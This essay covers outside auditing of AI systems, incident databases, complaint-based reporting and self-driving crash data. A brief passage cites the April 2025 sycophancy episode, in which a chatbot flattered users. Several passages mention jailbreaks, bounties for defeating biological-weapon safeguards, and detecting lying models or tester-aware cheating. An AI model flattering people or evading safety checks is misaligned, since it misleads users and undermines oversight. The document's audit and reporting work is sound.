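Ojewale and colleagues counted a failure only when the student's comments or rating indicated one. This method catches some of the failures that Potts and Sudhof call invisible, because students could report disappointments on the form that they never mentioned to the chatbot. But a student who believed a wrong answer would have reported a success. The researchers also asked for conversations worth reflecting on, told students not to submit anything sensitive, and recruited them at one university with a raffle for gift cards, so the 23.1% is not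 an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails students.

A group that donates complete records can avoid part of this problem. *FairFare* (2026) describes a tool built with a union of rideshare drivers in Colorado to estimate how much of each passenger's fare the platform keeps. Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed data on more than 76,000 trips, or about 1,700 each. Because the data cover ordinary trips as well as those that led to complaints, researchers can calculate an average for these drivers without the company's data. Union organisers said the results helped their state-level campaign. The average may not hold for other drivers if they differ from the 45 who took part.

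### Questioning the live product

An auditor can also open an ordinary account and test what the public gets, as Common Sense Media did with its teenage test accounts. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), researchers asked AI assistants to recommend local services and looked up the recommended doctors, facilities and firms in government registries, some of which record quality ratings or past misconduct. Because the registries are public, the researchers could check the answers without the developer's help. They found that assistants made up referrals when web search was unavailable, but limited their conclusion to the settings, services and period they tested.

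The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a larger audit in 2025, called *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. This is strong evidence that the assistants handled those questions badly, but the broadcasters chose the questions, so the rate may differ for the news answers people usually receive.

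In the harm formula, an audit of this kind estimates *p*, the chance of failure, for contexts the auditor selects. Unlike a developer's test before release, it covers the product as sold, with its web search, standing instructions and filters. Many researchers instead send their questions through the API, which lets other companies' software use a model, because it is easier to automate. Strauss and colleagues point out that the API may lack some of the safeguards in a company's own chatbot. A failure found through the API may therefore never occur in ChatGPT.

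A company could also treat testers differently if it recognised them. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleaner during official emissions tests than on the road. An outsider who sees only answers would struggle to rule this out for AI companies, though there is no need to assume they do it.

### Do outcomes matter more than access to the model?

Some auditors think the debate about access to models focuses on the wrong problem. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue that evaluation mostly requires attention to outcomes and that the idea of AI as a black box is largely a myth. Their organisation, Eticas, has spent a decade auditing systems from the outside, using experiments, records of results and reports from affected people. They think this approach suits poorer countries especially well, because it needs less money and technical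 equipment and involves the people affected. They found fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments of systems in use published over ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector in Latin America alone.

In an audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when patients are getting worse, Eticas found that the system was less accurate for younger women, and it did not need to examine the model's inner workings to do so. It compared the system's predictions with what happened to patients in 2,874 hospital records. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the men whom the system flagged did deteriorate, compared with 39% of the women. The system also missed at-risk younger women more often than other at-risk patients.

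But the auditors needed the hospital records, which the developer supplied. In another audit, Eticas examined a system that scored 3.9 million children for their risk of harm. The international body that had funded the system gave Eticas broad access to data. The system's headline accuracy score was 0.94 out of 1, but at the threshold used to trigger alerts, it missed about a quarter of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. The commissioning institutions never published the report. Amnesty International could not complete its audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana because the authorities refused it access. Galdon Clavell and Magaard acknowledge that records of what happens to people mostly do not exist, because developers have no incentive to collect them and many deployers lack the means.

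Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small programs to act as auditors and varied how many questions the auditors could put to a model, how much computing power they had, and how far they could see inside the model. More questions and more computing power helped more than inside access when the auditors measured the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Inside access mattered most for detecting a developer that passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. It also helped the auditors detect lies by language models, though most of the benefit came from the first layer they could see.

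These results support Galdon Clavell and Magaard when an auditor is looking for unfair treatment and can trust the answers, but not when the company may be cheating. However, the first two experiments used small artificial models, and asking a model extra questions is not the same as having records of what happened to people. Records can also become much less useful before an auditor receives them. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of tools that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage. They found that anonymising or trimming individual records could greatly increase the error in measured differences between groups.

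Outcomes are the only direct evidence of harm, but outsiders usually see too few of them to tell how common harm is. Suppose 20 people come forward to say they ended up in hospital after following the pharmacy chatbot's advice, and a journalist finds them all. If they are between 1% and 50% of all such patients, the true number is between 40 and 2,000. If the journalist knows only that the chatbot has between one million and ten million users, the rate could be anywhere from 4 to 2,000 per million users. Narrowing this 500-fold range much would require the company's records of use.

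The patients may also not know which version of the chatbot answered them. The pharmacy chain could have changed the underlying model, its standing instructions or its list of medicines between the first case and the last. Without dated records of these changes, nobody can tell whether one bad update harmed all 20 people, or whether the fault is still there.

### Obstacles to outside research

WildChat needed money as well as users' consent. The team ran out of budget for its GPT-4 chatbot in the summer of 2023 and suspended it for about four months. No university could afford to offer free access in return for data at the scale of ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users.

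Companies' rules can also hinder outside research. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited users from extracting answers automatically or bypassing safety measures. Developers have good reasons for both rules, but an audit may require thousands of automated questions, and a researcher cannot find out whether a safeguard works without trying to get past it. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. Such a ban can end a study halfway through, and a researcher who opens a new account to continue may be breaking the rules again.

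A researcher working in good faith is much more likely to be banned than sued, but one without a university's lawyers may not want to risk a lawsuit. In 2024, campaigners asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks, so that researchers could test AI systems for bias and other faults. The office refused, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' terms and control of accounts, not from that law.

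Even a permitted test may be impossible to repeat. WildChat was able to record which dated version of a model gave each answer because OpenAI offers such versions through its API. But someone who tests the ChatGPT website gets whatever OpenAI is running that day, and the company changed GPT-4o's personality several times without changing its name. If a second team cannot reproduce a fault, the company may have fixed the fault or the first team may have made a mistake. Developers also eventually withdraw old versions, after which outsiders can no longer repeat tests on them.

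Research programmes run by the companies solve some of these problems. They may offer free use of a model, or a contract that allows tests the rules would otherwise forbid. But the company decides who takes part, and Strauss and colleagues note that publication often requires its approval. The same is true of much joint research with universities. Embedded evaluators see more than other outsiders, but they work inside the company. European law gives vetted researchers a right to some data from the largest online platforms, which is a better basis for critical work than an invitation from a company.

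### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in March 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* ("red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They asked companies to protect researchers who report their findings responsibly from lawsuits and from account closures, the more common danger. To prevent companies from protecting only the researchers they like, the paper suggested letting universities or other independent bodies vet applicants and giving anyone whose account was closed a fair way to appeal. Several hundred people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

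A second paper led by Longpre, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), covers how people report the flaws they find. Software companies have long had procedures for reports of security holes, but someone who notices another kind of flaw, such as a chatbot giving worse medical advice in Spanish, may have nowhere to report it. The paper proposes a standard report form, programmes at each company that accept all kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them, and a shared system for passing reports on. Sharing matters because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its competitors' models too, and because companies that build on a faulty model need to know about its flaws.

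Companies have adopted parts of these proposals, but no large developer appears to have adopted the 2025 proposal in full. OpenAI had already promised not to take legal action against security researchers, and after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper it extended the promise to some academic research on model safety, without making the limits clear. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered rewards of up to $25,000 to testers who could defeat particular safeguards against biological weapons. The companies choose who takes part in these programmes and which faults count.

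Companies object that people could use research exemptions as cover for abuse. This is a real danger, because a researcher's attempt to get instructions for a weapon looks the same in the logs as anyone else's. Probably few of the 211 WildChat users who together sent the same jailbreak nearly 4,000 times were studying safety. Goyal and colleagues list other things people can do with ordinary API access, including extracting a model's training data and training a competing model on its answers. If users could claim to be researchers after a company caught them, the company would have a harder time enforcing its rules against anyone.

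That is a good argument against exempting anyone who claims an exemption, but a weaker one against an exemption with conditions. Researchers could register a study in advance, keep dangerous answers private and give the company time to fix a fault before they publish. If they registered with the company, it could recognise its testers, which would bring back the earlier problem. An independent body could hold the register instead, and reveal a researcher's identity only if the company tried to close the account.

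## Public databases of AI incidents

Incident databases collect cases in which an AI system hurt someone or nearly did. Anyone can read them, whereas a flaw report goes to the company that can fix the flaw. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020 and is now a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has an automated monitor that searches the news for such cases. A project at MIT sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by type and severity.

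### From a court filing to Incident 1558

On 9 April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The motion was full of wrong citations and other legal errors, which the opposing lawyers noticed. According to the legal news site Above the Law (2026), the partner Andrew Dietderich learned of the problem on a Thursday and wrote to the judge that Saturday. He admitted that the errors included "hallucinations", cases that AI tools had invented or misquoted. Three days after the letter, Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) and several newspapers reported the incident.

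The case is now Incident 1558 in the AI Incident Database. The entry's only editor, Daniel Atherton, attached three press reports and a link to the apology. Entries with slightly lower numbers concern events of 17 June, so he probably added this one at least two months after the motion.

Editors decide what to include by asking five questions, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. The current version is from October, after this entry, and uses the case as an example. The first question is whether there was a specific event, which here was the filing. The second is whether the source identifies an AI system, though editors don't need to know the exact model. The third is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The fourth is whether there was harm or a near miss beyond ordinary inconvenience,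 and the guide counts a court filing that someone later had to correct. The fifth is whether the evidence is good enough, which was easy to answer after the firm's own letter.

The guide excludes hallucinations that never leave private drafting, so there would normally be no entry if a junior lawyer had found the invented cases before the firm filed the motion. A near miss counts only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. Editors can record a case where a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned her daughter's voice, but they usually don't record one where a robot detects its own fault and shuts down. They could also add an entry if a pharmacist catches the pharmacy chatbot's dangerous advice at the counter, though usually not if the customer ignores the advice.

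The entry names the court, the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner and the court-appointed liquidators among those allegedly harmed. It is much vaguer about the technology, listing the developer as "Generative AI developers" and the system as the firm's "AI-assisted legal drafting workflow". Readers cannot find out which model produced the fictitious cases, so the entry is of little use to anyone deciding which product to buy. The entry also doesn't record how many motions the firm had prepared with AI without trouble. The editors record public allegations and try to make clear which facts the sources establish, but they do not investigate such details themselves.

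This incident was also unusually likely to come to light, because lawyers are paid to look for mistakes in their opponents' filings and a firm that has misled a court has to correct the record. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot at home has no opponent looking for mistakes in it.

### How the OECD's monitor works

The same case appears in the OECD's monitor under *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026), dated 21 April, the day the news broke. A language model wrote the entry's summary, chose its labels and explained why the case counted as an incident. The summary refers to "numerous fabricated legal citations", while Atherton's more careful entry attributes only some of the errors to AI.

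The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor compiles its entries from news articles. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events each day relate to AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The larger model then classifies each article, and the event gets the label given to the majority of its articles. Another model writes a summary of the event from three articles by highly ranked outlets. The software compares this summary with older ones, and a model decides whether to merge any that describe the same event.

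The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD says that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so the monitor may count an accident in March and the resulting lawsuit in September as two events. The AI Incident Database would attach the lawsuit to the original entry. The OECD's monitor can also fail to merge reports of the same event on a single day. Two of the first 17 items it listed for 12 November 2026 were about the suspected use of smart glasses to cheat in the same South Korean accountancy exam.

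Eight of those 17 items were *hazards*, events that could plausibly lead to harm but had not yet done so. They included a new Israeli cruise missile, a German start-up that had raised $30 million for military drone software, and a speech by a governor of the US Federal Reserve about jobs. The AI Incident Database leaves out forecasts and general risks, or files them separately as "issues". The two projects would treat several kinds of case differently:

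| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer files a motion with invented cases | Incident | Incident |
| A bystander prevents an injury by a robot | Incident (near harm) | Probably a hazard, if the press reports it |
| A start-up raises money for military AI | Excluded | Hazard |
| A study finds that chatbots recommend fake shops | Usually an issue | Incident |
| Someone sues over an incident already listed | Another report on the old entry | Possibly a new item |

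Laws on reporting serious incidents draw the line in yet other places.

The MIT *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* describes a project that uses language models to classify incidents by cause, type of risk and severity, based on reports in the AI Incident Database. Because the tracker relies on that database, it omits any incident the database lacks and is not a third independent count.

The tracker's severity ratings are also less reliable than its charts may suggest. Two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents, and their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. The team also improved its instructions for one set of categories using the same ten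 incidents on which it tested them, and it plans a larger study with separate cases. The source material is part of the difficulty. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, draws on more than 750 incidents and describes how often editors are unsure of an incident's cause or the extent of the harm.

### The latest counts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, compared with 233 for 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. It also reports that the OECD's monitor reached a peak of 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. At that rate the monitor would collect about 3,900 items a year, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD's own description gives both about 10 and about 30 items a day, and the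 Stanford average fits the lower number. By mid-November 2026 the monitor held about 19,000 incidents and hazards.

Even the total for one year in one database depends on who counts and when. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews found 346 incidents for 2025, 16 fewer than Stanford did. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database's figures for past years keep changing.

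More recent numbers come from Atherton's quarterly roundups of new entries. The table uses his *AI Incident Roundup* for autumn 2025 and his winter (2026) and summer (2026) editions. The last row comes from the highest entry number on the AI Incident Database's front page in mid-November.

| Period | New entries | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
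| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | about 210 | about 60 |

The pace has clearly increased, but these dates show when editors created the entries, not when the events happened. At least 45 of the 148 entries from May to July concern events before 2026, including one from 2020. At least 35 concern events in 2025, so a new count for that year would probably be well above 362. Atherton warns against using the clusters in a batch of entries to measure how often harm occurs, because they partly reflect what he happened to be researching.

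Each entry also adds one to the total, however much harm it covers. Incident 1558 concerns a single court motion. Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's moderation software reportedly banned by mistake, and Incident 1824 covers a Taiwanese scam with over 20,000 alleged victims.

### Why a rising count does not mean rising risk

Stanford's count of AI incidents rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by 60% from March to October 2025, from about 500 million to 800 million. If overall AI use also grew by 60% from 2024 to 2025, and nothing else changed, incidents per unit of use fell by about 3%.

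The number of entries depends on at least three things: how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and what share of the harm reaches the database. That share can change, for example if newspapers become more interested in AI or the editors have more time. The table shows what a 55% rise in entries would mean under different assumptions.

| Growth in use | Share of incidents that reach the database | Harmful incidents per use |
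|---|---|---|
| 20% | Unchanged | Up 29% |
| 55% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 60% | Unchanged | Down 3% |
| 60% | Up by a quarter | Down 22% |
| 60% | Down by a quarter | Up 29% |

I would not read anything into the 3%, because the periods do not match, ChatGPT is only one product, and a user who asks one question a week counts the same as one who asks 500. The incidents also match ChatGPT's users poorly, because Cybernews put 179 of its 346 cases for 2025 under deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people), and the people who make those often use other tools. A proper rate for deepfake scams would require the number of people scammers contacted, and one for invented citations would require the number of court filings prepared with AI, but nobody publishes either number.

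Data on how far passengers fly make it possible to measure how much safer aviation has become. According to the AI Incident Database's page on its criteria, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The growth in air travel would hide much of that improvement in a simple count of deaths. In AI, driverless cars come closest to having comparable data, because some crash reports can be compared with published mileage.

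The OECD does compare its incidents with all news about AI, and reports on its front page that they have fallen as a share of that news. But the share also depends on what else journalists write about. If newspapers published twice as many stories about AI companies' profits, the share would fall even if AI hurt as many people as before.

### What the news leaves out

Both databases depend heavily on press reports, though the AI Incident Database also accepts court documents, company disclosures and public notices. Its recent sources include a Japanese city's announcement that a self-driving bus had hit a stone wall and a New York medical school's letter to patients about the unauthorised use of their data.

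Stanford HAI describes the database's coverage as skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's monitor works in many languages, but it includes only events that a news outlet has covered. While looking into fake videos around Kosovo's 2026 election, Atherton searched local reports for earlier cases that the foreign press had ignored. As a result, 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. There is no reason to think that a tenth of the world's AI incidents happen there, and a similar search in almost any other small country might add just as many entries.

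Some harm would not make the news even if there were many more reporters. Suppose a company's hiring software ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men. Each rejected woman receives the same letter as hundreds of other applicants and cannot know that the software made the difference, so there is no event for a journalist to describe or an editor to date. If researchers later found the pattern in the company's records, the AI Incident Database would normally file their study as an issue rather than an incident, because its guide excludes patterns that cannot be traced to particular events.

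### Aggregated individual reporting

To find such patterns, Dai, Raji and colleagues propose in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that people affected by a particular system, such as a bank's lending software, file reports about it. An administrator would analyse the reports as they accumulate and act if they show a problem. A single report of a refused loan may mean nothing, since banks turn down many applicants for good reasons.

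Dai and colleagues take as their model the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. It collects reports about individual patients, and health officials search them for side effects that turn up more often than expected. Early in the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the added risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues think that officials could have confirmed this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start.

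Suppose that 20% of a bank's loan applicants belong to a particular ethnic group, and that a charity receives 100 reports of unfair refusals. If applicants from every group are equally likely to file a report, about 20 of the reports should come from this group, though chance will typically move the number up or down by about four. The probability of getting 35 or more by chance is about 1 in 3,000, so if 35 reports come from the group, the charity has good reason to investigate.

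This is the simplest form of such a test, and real use would require a stricter one. A charity that checks 300 groups, divided by age, sex, ethnicity and neighbourhood, has roughly a one in ten chance of finding at least one result this extreme even if the bank treats everyone fairly. Checking again each week as new reports arrive makes a false alarm more likely.

Uneven willingness to report is harder to deal with. A campaign may have told members of the group about the charity, making them 1.5 times as likely as others to report the same experience. The charity should then expect about 27 reports from them instead of 20. It would receive 35 or more by chance about once in 18 tries, so evidence that looked strong is now weak. The error can also go the other way. If the bank wrongly refuses members of the group twice as often as others, but they are only half as likely to complain, the charity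 will receive about 20 reports from them and notice nothing.

Dai and colleagues discuss three ways to handle this. The administrator can accept the reports as they are, assume a limit on how much reporting rates differ between groups, or verify some of the reports to learn who files them. With a limit of 1.5, the charity in the loan example could raise the alarm at 50 reports but not at 35. However, it would miss smaller injustices, and nobody may know whether 1.5 is the right limit.

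The test also cannot show why a group has more reports. Its members may have had lower incomes on average, which is why Dai and colleagues, in their version of the example, look for refusals of financially healthy applicants. The charity would need to ask about finances as well as ethnicity, and longer forms tend to put people off. It would also need to know what share of all applicants belong to the group. The bank has that information, so missing exposure data is still a problem, but a smaller one, because a few percentages are much easier to publish than individual loan files or private conversations.

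What a reporting system can achieve also depends on who runs it. OpenAI could link reports about ChatGPT to a particular update and withdraw that update, but it could also ignore the reports. An outside charity can go to the press or to court, but knows little about the product beyond what the reports contain. A hospital that uses AI to write up doctors' appointments is somewhere between the two, since it can warn its doctors about errors and press the supplier to fix them. Dai and some of the same colleagues have studied doctors' feedback on a product of this kind.

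Collecting complaints achieves less if nobody looks for patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints on to banks, which must respond to each one. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted. In contrast, when Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching, it found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of them and that people who did not speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm.

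Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system for AI that fits their definition and is in mainstream use. They suggest that social media served as an informal substitute during the sycophancy episode of April 2025, when likes and reposts showed OpenAI how many people had noticed the same fault. Reports on Reddit of users developing spiritual delusions drew a much weaker response. Those cases were more complicated, and readers came across them as separate personal stories.

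### What incident records are good for

Incident records are much better at showing that something can go wrong, and how, than at showing how often it does. Developers and deployers can turn a past incident into a test for the next version of a product. In August 2026, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton argued on the AI Incident Database's blog that the records become more valuable when people use them this way to prevent repeat incidents.

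Journalists and governments use the records to follow which problems are attracting attention. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and health, and tracks each one's share of the coverage. This is a sensible use of the data because the monitor measures media coverage. The problems in a theme may still be causing as much harm as before, even if the theme's share of coverage is shrinking.

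Comparing similar entries can also reveal a cause that one case would not. At least nine of the 148 entries from May to July concern AI errors in legal documents. They involve both general chatbots and Westlaw CoCounsel, a legal research tool, so buying software made for lawyers may not be enough to avoid the problem. One entry concerns an Indian tribunal that reportedly relied on invented precedents in a decision. Another, from July 2025, concerns a brief by Boies Schiller Flexner, one of the parties listed as harmed by Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. Sullivan & Cromwell already had rules on using AI and checking citations, but its staff had not followed them. These entries give law firms good reason to have someone confirm that every cited case exists before sending out a document, even though nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings cite an invented case.

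## Driverless cars and medical devices, where reporting is compulsory

Reporting to incident databases is voluntary, but American law requires companies to report many crashes of self-driving cars, as well as deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices. Much of this information is public. Researchers have combined the car reports with mileage to compare one company's software with human drivers, but the public has learned much less from the reports on medical AI.

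### What companies must report about a crash

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report their crashes. It used an existing law that lets it demand reports from anyone when it is looking for safety defects. The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the companies it names, which include Ford and the chip maker Nvidia.

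The Order distinguishes two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system*, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least under certain conditions. *Level 2 driver assistance* can steer and control speed, but a human still has to watch the road. The duty to report applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that the software handed control back just before impact.

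| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag going off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
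| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | By the 15th of the next month, if the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

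NHTSA publishes the reports but removes personal details, including the exact day of the crash. Companies can ask it to withhold three other items: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating under the conditions the company designed it for, and the written account of the crash. These are some of the most useful items for outsiders. Without the version, for example, they cannot tell whether crashes became more common after a software update.

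Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report a serious crash, had to report even very slight damage by automated vehicles, and had to file a report every month even if nothing had happened. The amendment relaxed these requirements. It also stopped requiring reports on driver-assistance crashes where the only trigger was that the car needed towing, a change that Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised. The new damage threshold makes trends harder to follow, since the number of reports could fall in June 2025 without any change in how the cars drive.

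The Order also lasts only three years from April 2025. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* described a plan to replace it with a permanent rule. NHTSA has dropped a proposal for a separate, voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

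Even when reporting is compulsory, companies can report only the crashes they know about. A robotaxi operator has cameras and sensors on every car, but a manufacturer of privately owned cars with driver assistance may learn of a crash only if the owner calls, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore warns that a manufacturer whose cars automatically send back crash data may report more crashes than one whose cars do not. Ranking manufacturers by number of reports would make those with better monitoring look less safe.

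### From crash reports to a crash rate

The Order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

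Waymo divides its reported crashes by these miles and compares the result with crash rates for human drivers in the same cities:

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

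The first row is based on about 182 crashes, compared with about 1,020 predicted by the benchmark. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 79% to 85% fewer injury crashes, which allows for chance in Waymo's count but assumes the benchmark is exactly right. The last row is based on only about three crashes, compared with 58 expected, so its interval is wider, at roughly 85% to 99% fewer. There are too few deaths for a useful comparison of fatal crashes alone.

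Waymo publishes the report number of each crash it counted, so anyone can check NHTSA's files for crashes it left out. The mileage is Waymo's own figure, but if the company had overstated it by 10%, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 80%.

Peer-reviewed studies based on fewer miles reached similar results. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles to October 2023. It found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police than the human benchmarks. A follow-up in 2025 extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and separated 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

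### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo's researchers carried out these studies and had to make several choices about the human benchmark, including how to account for unreported crashes. Waymo has to report every injury crash, but NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82% fewer. The correction is based on a national estimate, and reporting rates may differ in the cities where Waymo operates.

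Robotaxis drive mostly where customers want rides, often in busy areas with more crashes, so comparing them with the average for a whole city could make them look worse than they are. To adjust for this, Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most. This is reasonable, but it adds a statistical model that outsiders have to trust or rebuild.

A third objection is that Waymo's new cars should not be compared with a human fleet that includes many old ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that addressed this. The analysis found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than against people driving the latest cars with modern safety features. The age of the cars therefore explains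 little of the difference.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tried to avoid the correction for missing crashes. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), had not yet passed peer review in July. *Rise of the machines* began with 1,692 crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered only 977 separate incidents, partly because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both reported the same Cruise crashes. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the incidents, such as those where a human was driving or the car had only touched a parking-gate arm.

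They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. This left Waymo's driverless cars with 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

This method is weakened by its dependence on judgment, because the reviewers knew which crashes involved driverless cars. But their errors could account for the whole difference only if they had wrongly dismissed more than two Waymo crashes for every one they counted. The method is also slow, since three people had to read hundreds of descriptions. Teoh and colleagues say this will become unsustainable as fleets grow. The method also could not be used on a company that kept its descriptions secret.

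The results also varied by city. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Waymo's own comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but IIHS included crashes without injuries, and its data ended in 2024. IIHS also used the human average for the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs, which probably accounts for part of the difference between the two San Francisco figures.

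All of this evidence suggests that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate. It does not cover motorways, which the benchmarks leave out, or other companies' cars.

### Companies that do not publish their mileage

Researchers can still learn something about the other companies from the types of crash they report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crashes for automated vehicles with the mix for human drivers. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether automated vehicles crash more often than human drivers.

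Waymo's figures show how easily someone could misread such a comparison. Its cars had a rate of rear-end injury crashes 48% lower than that of human drivers. Yet these crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers, because the rates of other types, such as crashes at intersections, were lower by a much larger margin. A reader who saw only the shares might conclude that Waymo's cars had a serious problem with rear-end crashes.

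An incident rate can mislead when the incidents and the mileage come from different sources. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided the number of driverless-car entries in the AI Incident Database by 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California. The number of entries hardly changed over time, while the rate per mile appeared to fall, though neither trend was statistically significant. The miles came only from California but the incidents came from several places, so the resulting figure of 1.67 incidents per million miles is not the rate for any actual fleet.

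### Dangerous driving without a crash

A driverless car that blocks an ambulance may cause a patient's death without touching anything, and the Order would not require a report. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes cars driving into active emergency scenes or failing to respond to flares and flashing lights. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

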